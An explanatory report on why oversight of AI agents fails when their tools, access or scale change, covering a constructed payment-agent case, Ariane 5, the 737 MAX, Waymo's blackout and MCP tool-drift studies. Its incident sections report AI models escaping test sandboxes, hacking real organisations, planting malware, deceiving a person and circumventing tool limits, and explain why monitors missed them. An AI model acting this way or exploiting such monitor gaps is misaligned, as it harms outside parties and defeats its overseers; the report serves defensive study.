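# How Oversight of AI Agents Loses Validity as Their Tools and Environment Change

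## What an oversight guarantee assumes about the environment

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, browse the web, answer customers and pay bills. The people responsible for an agent oversee it by writing an argument that it is safe enough, having a person or program watch its actions, and setting rules about what it may do on its own. Each of these methods assumes something about the agent's environment, usually that its tools are the same as when someone checked them. But other people own many of those tools and keep changing them. After a change, the oversight can still run as designed but no longer prevent the harm it was meant to prevent.

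### Tools, action spaces and affordances

A tool is a function, an API (the set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another) or a program that an agent can call. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or editing a file. An agent's tools and their parameters determine its action space, the set of actions it can take at a given time. A chatbot with no payment tool can recommend a transfer but cannot make one. Agents increasingly have access to payment tools. Stein counted 47 public servers with such tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

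An affordance is something the environment lets an agent do, such as send money or reach the internet. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) distinguishes affordances from capabilities. A system's capabilities are everything it could do in some setting, while its affordances determine which of them it can exercise in its present one. Apollo recommended that auditors examine any proposal to change a system's affordances. This assumes that someone proposes the change, but when an outside company updates a tool, the agent may gain an affordance that nobody on the agent's side proposed.

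Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains the protocol's parts using the example of a flight booking. The host is the assistant that the traveller talks to. A client inside the host requests a list of tools from the booking company's server, then calls one to search for flights and another to take payment. The MCP specification requires a tool's definition to include a name and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters the tool accepts. The definition normally also includes a description in ordinary language. It does not include the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. A server's tools may change over time. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers supporting change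 notices send them to subscribed clients.

Registries list MCP servers so that people can find them. Errico and colleagues warn against treating a listing as a sign of quality, because the MCP registry requires only proof that the publisher controls a code repository or a web domain, and nobody reviews the code.

### Safety cases, monitors and permission models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give it four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and a scope within which the case holds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote the classic definition, which likewise describes a system as safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". They also stress that engineers maintain the safety case until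 they retire the system.

A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews tool calls and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic asks users to tell the classifier which code repositories, storage and web domains their organisation trusts. Like any assumption about the environment, this list can become wrong when the environment changes, for example if somebody else takes over a trusted domain.

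A permission model is the set of rules that determine which actions an agent may take alone, which need approval and which are barred. Claude Code has "deny", "ask" and "allow" rules. It checks them in that order and applies the first match. A rule that consists only of a tool's name matches every use of that tool.

### The guarantee as a conditional

An oversight guarantee is a claim that some safeguard keeps an AI's harm below a stated level, provided stated assumptions hold. It has the form:

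**If assumptions A hold, safeguard M keeps harm below S.**

The level S can be anything people can estimate. In the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, it is a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A purchasing department would more likely pick a sum of money. Buhl and colleagues also specify part of A. They allow for one year of expected improvement in scaffolding (the software around the model) and prompting, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the developer must prepare a new case. Those assumptions concern how capable the system may become. For an agent that works through other people's tools, A must also include assumptions about the tools.

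*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests where such entries would go. Its worked example is a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The company vouches for the agent as configured, including its scaffold and permissions. A separate list covers what the case relies on but the company does not vouch for, including the base model as supplied, the internet and the wider network. The base model and the internet can change without RobotCorp doing anything.

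If A becomes false, the conditional remains true but no longer applies, so harm may be above or below S. The safeguard M can still pass every test of whether it works as designed, because its designers assumed A when they wrote the tests.

### A purchasing agent

Take a constructed example, a purchasing agent at a manufacturing company. The agent can read the purchasing inbox, look up suppliers, and call `draft_payment`, a tool that an outside vendor supplies through an MCP server. The tool takes a supplier, an amount and an invoice number, and places a draft in the company's banking software. A person must approve every transfer, so a clerk opens each draft and releases it. The company wants to lose less than €1,000 a year to payments that nobody approved, and it relies on these safeguards:

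- A permission rule allows `draft_payment` without a prompt, because a draft is harmless.
- A monitor alerts the finance team if the agent ever calls a separate tool for sending payments.
- The safety case contains the claim "no tool moves money", with the vendor's documentation and a week of tests on a dummy account as evidence.

The safety case argues that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing (an inability argument). That inability comes entirely from the limits of the system's tools, since the model itself is capable of filling in a payment form.

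In June the vendor updates its server and adds an optional parameter, `submit`, to `draft_payment`. If the caller sets it to true, the server sends the payment to the bank at once; if it is left out, the tool makes a draft as before. Other customers had asked for the feature because they approve invoices in a different system. The bank credential that the manufacturer gave the server at installation already lets it submit payments, because the bank offers no narrower one.

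Two weeks later, a genuine supplier emails to ask for same-day payment. The agent reads the current definition of `draft_payment`, finds the new parameter and sets it to true because that is the quickest way to meet the request. The permission system looks up the tool's name and allows the call. The monitor watches for a different tool and raises no alert. The clerk finds no draft to approve. The claim "no tool moves money" became false when the parameter was added, two weeks before this payment.

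This example involves no attacker, and the agent never exceeds its permissions. Anthropic has pointed out that the US government's frameworks for securing AI systems deal with outside attackers and deliberate misuse by people, neither of which covers a well-functioning agent that does harm within its permissions. A more robust agent would not have helped. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, lists schema changes among the ordinary disturbances that agents should handle gracefully, but an agent that copes well with a changed schema will find `submit` and use it. The survey also recommends that irreversible actions, including external payments, wait for a person's authorisation. The company believed it had such a rule, but it had attached the rule to a route that payments no longer had to take.

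Name-based rules like the company's are common in real systems. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) has required web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between agent and server can authorise a call without reading the rest of it. Claude Code supports finer rules, which can deny a call because of one parameter's value, but for MCP tools the user has to pass these rules on the command line because the program skips them in a settings file. But someone has to know about `submit` to write a rule against it. If the vendor had instead made submission the default, a rule against `submit:true` would have missed every call that left the parameter out, because Claude Code compares only the parameters that the model writes.

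### Proofs depend on the tools too

A mathematical proof of safety also depends on the environment, though this dependence is easier to see. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a system for agents that make payments and bookings. The agent must attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects agreed limits, such as a budget. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The limits then hold at every instant, even if the agent is hostile, provided that a list of explicit assumptions is true.

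One of these, coverage, concerns the tools. Write E(s, s′) when a call that starts in state s can really bring the system to state s′, and D(s, s′) when the written model of the tool includes that step. Coverage requires, for every permitted call:

E(s, s′) ⟹ D(s, s′)

The written model must include every step that can happen, though it may also include steps that never do. The guarantee also assumes fidelity, meaning that the system's records remain a valid description of the world, and adequacy, meaning that the agreed limits, when applied to those records, give the parties the protection they want.

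The Airlock would have stopped the call in the purchasing example, because it also checks that the tool's written model includes the call's inputs, and the model does not include `submit`. It would not have stopped the variant in which the vendor changes the default, because the inputs there are the same as before. The agent proves from the old model that the call only creates a draft, the Airlock accepts the proof because it is valid under that model, and the payment goes out. This is a failure of coverage if the system's records show the transfer, and of fidelity if they still show a draft.

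### Kinds of change

The purchasing agent's surroundings can change in other ways, and so can the agent.

| Change | Example | Assumption it can make false |
|---|---|---|
| A tool behaves differently under the same name | `draft_payment` gains `submit` | Calling `draft_payment` moves no money |
| Someone adds or removes tools | The vendor adds `pay_batch` | The monitor knows every payment tool |
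| Access or authority widens | Finance connects a second bank account | The agent can reach only one account |
| The scale of use grows | Drafts rise from 20 a day to 2,000 | The clerk reads each draft before approving it |
| The agent alters its own memory or tools | It saves a note that suppliers like same-day payment | The agent behaves as it did in testing |

The `submit` update is a case of silent drift, in which a tool or server changes what it offers but keeps the same name and identifiers. Errico and colleagues describe attackers who do this deliberately, publishing a benign server and altering it once people trust it. The effect on the guarantee is the same whatever the vendor's motive.

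Removing a tool can also break an assumption. Without the supplier lookup, the agent might take bank details from the email it is processing. An agent can also have wider authority for a long time without using it, as with the bank credential. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists such excess access, meaning more tools or privileges than the task needs, among the conditions that can lead to failures. Growth in use is the easiest change to overlook, because every tool still does what it did at the time of the review.

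Changes that an agent makes to itself are easy to confuse with a change of model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as four parts that can each change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its past attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The underlying model was the same throughout, so a record of model versions would have shown no change.

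Every change in the table can happen while the model stays the same. Replacing the model is a separate change, as when a developer retires one version and the company moves its agent to the next, and not every guarantee still holds afterward. Ciliberto and colleagues show that if an agent can act only through the Airlock, a new agent requires no new argument about what the tools do, though the argument still depends on the tools, the host machine and outside services. A guarantee based on how often one model refused bad requests does not automatically carry over to a new model.

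Many changes are harmless. If the vendor corrected a spelling mistake in a description, made the server faster, or added a tool that reports whether an invoice has arrived, every assumption in the company's safety case would still be true. Even if an assumption becomes false, harm may not have exceeded the stated level. The company lost nothing in the two weeks between the update and the urgent email, and if its bank telephoned before releasing any payment over €100, the year's losses might well have stayed under €1,000. But the company would have had no grounds to expect this, because nobody had included the bank's calls in the safety case.

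## Failures caused by assumptions that were not rechecked

The purchasing agent is invented, but similar failures have destroyed a rocket and two airliners, blocked streets in San Francisco, and let AI models break into companies' real systems. In each case, people relied on a safeguard without checking an assumption behind it. Public inquiries have examined the older failures more closely than anyone has examined those of AI agents.

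### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry board, traced the loss to software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. It ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One step converted a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a signed 16-bit integer. Such an integer can hold only a limited range of values, so the conversion was safe on one condition:

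−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and added protective code for four of them. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80% and partly because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values in range. They were right for Ariane 4, because its flight path in the first 40 seconds could not produce a horizontal bias too large for that range.

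Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a value related to that velocity exceeded the range the software could convert, and the guidance unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

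The calculation aligned the unit before launch and had no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well.

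None of the project's tests combined the real unit with the Ariane 5 flight path. The partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier's otherwise rigorous tests did not include it. The full-system simulations included it but used software stand-ins for the two units. The project had planned to connect the real ones but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The board accepted the technical reasons for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the crash, investigators ran the real software with the actual flight data and reproduced the failure.

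The board also found that the decision to leave the three variables unprotected was hard for any outside reviewer to see, because the source code contained no explanation of it and the project had a great deal of documentation. Several partners had agreed to the decision. The board recommended switching the alignment function off at lift-off and adding flight-path data to specifications and tests. It also told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and its justification documents about values supplied by other equipment.

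### Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX changed the system that pilots had to oversee by adding MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard if MCAS activated by mistake, assuming that they would recognise the fault and counter it promptly. Indonesia's transport safety committee, which investigated the first of the two crashes, concluded in 2019 that this assumption was consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect.

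The assumption was easier to defend for the original design, in which MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The equivalent for an agent would be a refund tool whose limit rises from €60 to €250 while the approval procedure stays the same.

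No one fully reassessed the larger limit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the increase to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers said they did not. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested mistaken MCAS activations in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault that could cause them, so the tests left out the other cockpit alarms that such a fault sets off. Also in 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function.

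In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. The revised system also cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

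### Waymo and the San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers were without power.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it occasionally sends a request for a confirmation check before it crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company added these requests out of caution during its early deployment. They added little work when the fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. But the precaution depends on requests arriving slowly enough for someone to answer each one promptly.

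That Saturday, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. But they sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Some invented figures show how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 people each answer two requests a minute, or 2,400 an hour in total. If 2,300 requests arrive every hour, the average wait stays under a minute. If requests rise by just 30%, to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after two hours a car that has just stopped will wait half an hour.

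Testing a single car would not have revealed the problem, because each car behaved sensibly. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are also largely unrelated, so they rarely arrive together, but a blackout triggers them across the whole fleet. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

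Lost cellular service may have contributed to the delays, along with the backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection cannot get an answer, however many people are on duty. In its account, Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the networks.

Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is now refining the confirmation procedure to match its current scale, and is sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars make fewer confirmation requests as a result, Waymo will be relying less on its human check, and safety at dark junctions will depend more on how well the cars decide alone.

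### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models reached the open internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environment for all three exercises.

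Anthropic assumed that this environment had no internet connection, and relied on that assumption in two ways. It told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic acknowledged that running models without these safeguards is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. Neither decision was unusual in itself. Anthropic had run cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025, mostly in environments without a connection, and it removes the safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do.

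The environment did have a connection, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. This misconfiguration meant that the statement in the prompt was already false when the models first read it; no tool had drifted and nobody had issued an update. The incidents are therefore evidence of what can happen when nobody tests an assumption, but they don't indicate how quickly a tested assumption goes out of date.

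Neither company had carefully checked the connections before the evaluations began, and neither watched the logs in real time. By late July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic looked for intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

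The search had a similar weakness, because it covered only the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and some other runs also had access. The company noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious.

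In the incident that concerns Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because its name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. In a third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it concluded that the system was real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, but the command did not work and the model went on to enter an outsider's system.

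### How much the false assumption explains

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had revised this view, and it now also attributes the models' behaviour to two alignment failures. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if that could cause harm.

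The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original transcript, with or without edits to what it had seen. Without edits, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69% of restarts. The rate was 67% when researchers inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and zero when the operator prohibited it. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and a reminder that it had no permission changed its behavior much more than further proof that the company was real. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

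In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic believes that none of the four earlier incidents would have happened in a sealed environment, but correcting the false statement would not have been enough to make the models safe on an open connection.

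Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation and tested eight of its models on them. One scenario was a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. The other was a set of ordinary software tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved. In the hacking exercise, "severely harmful" covers faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

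| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but both do worse than Opus 4.6 in the hacking exercise. The same environment can evidently be much more dangerous with one model than with another. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Also, in every harmful run of the exercise that Anthropic reviewed, the model in some way treated the situation as fake, which was correct in the simulation but not in the real incidents.

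### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several monitors. The classifiers that block hacking in its released models would have stopped all three. They would also have stopped any legitimate exercise, because the instructions alone were enough to trigger them. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident.

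The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. That exemption makes sense only if exercises stay inside their environment, and that assumption had failed.

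A monitor that reads transcripts after the event did worst on the most serious case, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The rate was this low because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. The monitor would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. It would probably have missed the internal model's incident if that model had not written that it had caused harm.

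### Remedies, and a further set of incidents

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a new real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, though Anthropic had designed it with those incidents in mind.

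Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow certain practices. The test environment has no internet access by default, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should confirm that the exercise is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other routes.

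Another practice is to state boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the factual statement becomes false, and a model that notices may draw its own conclusions about what else is untrue. The instruction still applies in that case, but it works only if the model obeys it, so Anthropic combines it with isolation and monitoring.

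In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from both evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
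- using outside services to get around limits in Claude's own page-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

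The page-fetching cases are the most directly relevant to oversight guarantees. Anyone who assumed that the tool's limits also limited what Claude could reach would have been wrong, even though the tool had not changed, because Claude could get around those limits through other web services.

### What the cases share, and where the comparison is weak

In the first three cases, the machinery largely did what its designers had specified. Ariane's reference unit shut down after an error, MCAS responded to the reading it received, and Waymo's cars requested confirmation before crossing. Testing each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Each case lacked a test of the whole system under the new conditions. Such a test was technically feasible for Ariane 5, and in Anthropic's case it only required trying the connection.

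Backups gave less protection than expected because they shared assumptions with the systems they backed up. Ariane's second unit relied on the same limit as the first, and Anthropic's transcript monitor relied on the same false statement as the model it was checking. Adding a second monitor to an agent helps little if both monitors rely on the same tool description being true.

These failures can happen without divided responsibility. Waymo designed both its cars' driving system and the confirmation procedure, and the procedure still did not keep up as its fleet grew. Responsibility was divided in the other cases, since Ariane 5 had many contractors, Boeing had a regulator and Anthropic had Irregular.

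These cases don't show how often an unchecked assumption leads to harm, because investigators study crashes, not reused software that kept working. Most unchecked assumptions may well be harmless.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest when it comes to establishing the cause of a failure. Ariane's software gave the same result whenever it received the same flight data, so the board could establish the cause beyond reasonable doubt and remove it. Anthropic cannot do this with a model. Its internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when researchers restarted it from nearby points, it continued attacking in most runs. Fixing the environment also does not change the model's tendencies, as the UK incident showed.

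Agents also search for alternatives when they are blocked, so a gap in their containment that looks too obscure to matter is more likely to cause trouble than a similar gap in a machine that follows a fixed course. Ariane 5's flight path produced the out-of-range number, whereas the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets when it could not reach its intended one.

The older cases are also easier than an agent's in one respect, because the people responsible already had the information they needed. Ariane's partners knew the new flight path and chose to leave it out of the requirements, Boeing raised the MCAS limit itself, and Waymo knew how many cars it had. The company with the purchasing agent did not know that `draft_payment` had changed, and the vendor was not obliged to tell the company.

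## How often agents' tools change and when to recheck them

If nobody tells a company when its agents' tools change, it has to check for itself, so it needs to know roughly how often changes happen. Three studies from 2026 of tools that agents reach through MCP report headline figures ranging from 12% to 55%. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Two of the studies use the official MCP registry, which stores a short record about each server but not the server's tools.

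### Registry records over 89 days

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed the registry's history from 120 copies saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026. They cover 19,099 servers over 88.6 days, during which the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server in each copy, Bharti computed two hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text that change if even one character of the text changes. One hash covered every field of the server's record, and the other covered only its description, a blurb of at most 100 characters. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, publishers cannot edit a version once it is out, so a record normally changes because its publisher has released a new version.

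Bharti then took all the servers listed on a given date and counted those whose record differed at any point in the next 30 days. Across 60 starting dates, an average of 11.9% had changed. Those 30-day periods overlap heavily, so three periods that do not overlap are a better guide to the uncertainty. They gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The share rose to 16.3% after 60 days and 19.1% after 89, but the last figure relies on a few starting dates when the registry was still small. Descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% within 30 days and 6.9% within 89.

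Most changes came from a small minority of servers. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow for at least ten intervals between copies, 75.2% never changed, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers also changed more often than old ones. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

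### Why compounding the daily rate gives the wrong answer

On a typical day, 1.47% of the registry's records changed. It is tempting to turn this into a 30-day figure by compounding, as one would with interest:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

This is three times the share that Bharti measured. A gap like this can arise when some servers change more than once. For example, if 15 servers in a registry of 1,000 change every day, there are 450 changes in 30 days. If no server changes twice, 450 servers (45%) will have changed by the end. If the same 15 change every day, only 15 (1.5%) will have. The daily rate is 1.5% in both cases, so the 30-day share can't be calculated from it alone.

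Compounding gives an answer between these extremes because it assumes that every server is equally likely to change on any given day, whether or not it has changed before. After the first day, 985 servers are unchanged. On the second day, 1.5% of those 985 change, and the same share of the remaining unchanged servers changes each day after that. After 30 days, about 635 are still unchanged and 36% have changed.

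The real registry is closer to the case where the same servers keep changing. The 15,805 changes Bharti counted came from only 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each. Over time, more of each day's changes fall on servers that have already changed, so the error from compounding grows. After 89 days, compounding predicts that 73% of records will have changed, nearly four times the measured share.

For 36.7% of servers in the registry, the current version had been published less than 30 days earlier. Many of those servers had only just joined the registry, so they had no earlier record that could have gone out of date. The percentage is therefore not evidence for the incorrect compounded figure, although the two are very close.

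Someone who planned audits by compounding the rate of change would expect half of them to be out of date after 47 days. If they reviewed every server at that interval, they would spend most of their time rereading unchanged text, and the reviews would still be far too infrequent for the 350 servers that changed at least ten times in three months.

### Changes between published versions

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a single copy of the registry in August 2026 and compared the successive versions of each server. Of the 21,643 servers, only 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, the software packages they offer or the web address where they run.

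Kraishan found silent drift, meaning changes under the same identifiers, in 40.6% of the multi-version servers. This figure counts any rewritten description, and 36.4% of the servers had at least one, so many of the changes may be only rewording.

More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their web address to a different host. An agent that already uses one of these servers will send its requests to a new machine under the old name, and the protocol does not notify anyone. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry's data.

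At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first being published, so a reviewer on release day may be reading a version that is about to be replaced. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness, according to an automated code scan. But the scanner was right about only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand, and careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the weaknesses.

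None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A publisher can therefore rename a tool, add a parameter or rewrite the instructions the model reads, and the registry will have no record of the change.

### Changes in the tools themselves

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing tools, but it begins with a two-part field study of the tools themselves.

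Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, having found them through keyword searches on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers. In the first week 72.7% of the servers worked, and by the twelfth only 52.0% did. They attribute the decline mainly to compatibility problems that arose as the servers changed.

For the second part, they collected 515 servers and 9,273 past versions from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and compared the tools in each server's first and latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%, or 54.6% in total. Adding an optional parameter, the change that defeated the purchasing company's safeguards, was among the six most common changes on both npm and Smithery.

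This sample over-represents actively maintained servers. Liu and colleagues started with 1,461 packages and dropped those they could not get to run. The remaining servers had an average of 18 published versions each, compared with about 3.4 in Kraishan's census.

### What each figure counts

| Figure | What changed | Out of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% (Bharti) | Any field of the registry record | All listed servers | 30 days |
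| 51.1% (Kraishan) | Description, packages or web address | Servers with more than one version | Up to 11 months |
| 54.6% (Liu and colleagues) | A tool's definition, or whether the tool exists | Tools in the first versions of 515 servers | First version to latest |

Bharti's and Kraishan's figures are closer once the servers Kraishan excluded are counted. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, which make up more than half of the registry, because they cannot have changed between versions. With them included, 21% of all servers had changed since first being listed. In Bharti's panel, about 25% of servers changed at some point in 89 days, but Bharti counted changes to any field, while Kraishan counted changes to only three fields.

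Liu and colleagues' figure cannot be converted into a monthly rate because the time between the first and latest versions differs from server to server. It is still the most relevant of the three figures to an oversight guarantee, because an agent acts on tool definitions rather than registry descriptions.

A registry entry is poor evidence that the server behind it still works. Servers rarely leave the registry (only 133 of the names in Bharti's panel were missing at the end), but live servers disappear much faster. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the open internet for MCP servers and found 464 on 21 July 2026. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable. This loss was much faster than the one on Smithery, probably because many of Padilla's servers were short-lived projects on shared hosting.

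### Registry text is not live behaviour

Neither registry study measured how often tools' behavior changes. Bharti states explicitly that a server whose tools change under a fixed description counts among the 75% that "never change". If the purchasing company's vendor had updated `draft_payment` on its own machines without publishing a new version, the registry record would have stayed the same. Liu and colleagues would have seen the new `submit` parameter, but they would have missed the variant in which the vendor changes only the default, unless the vendor also rewrote the tool's definition.

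In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same call to two releases of DBHub, a database server. One release altered the database despite being in read-only mode, while the other rejected the call. Comparing the tool definitions would not reveal this difference.

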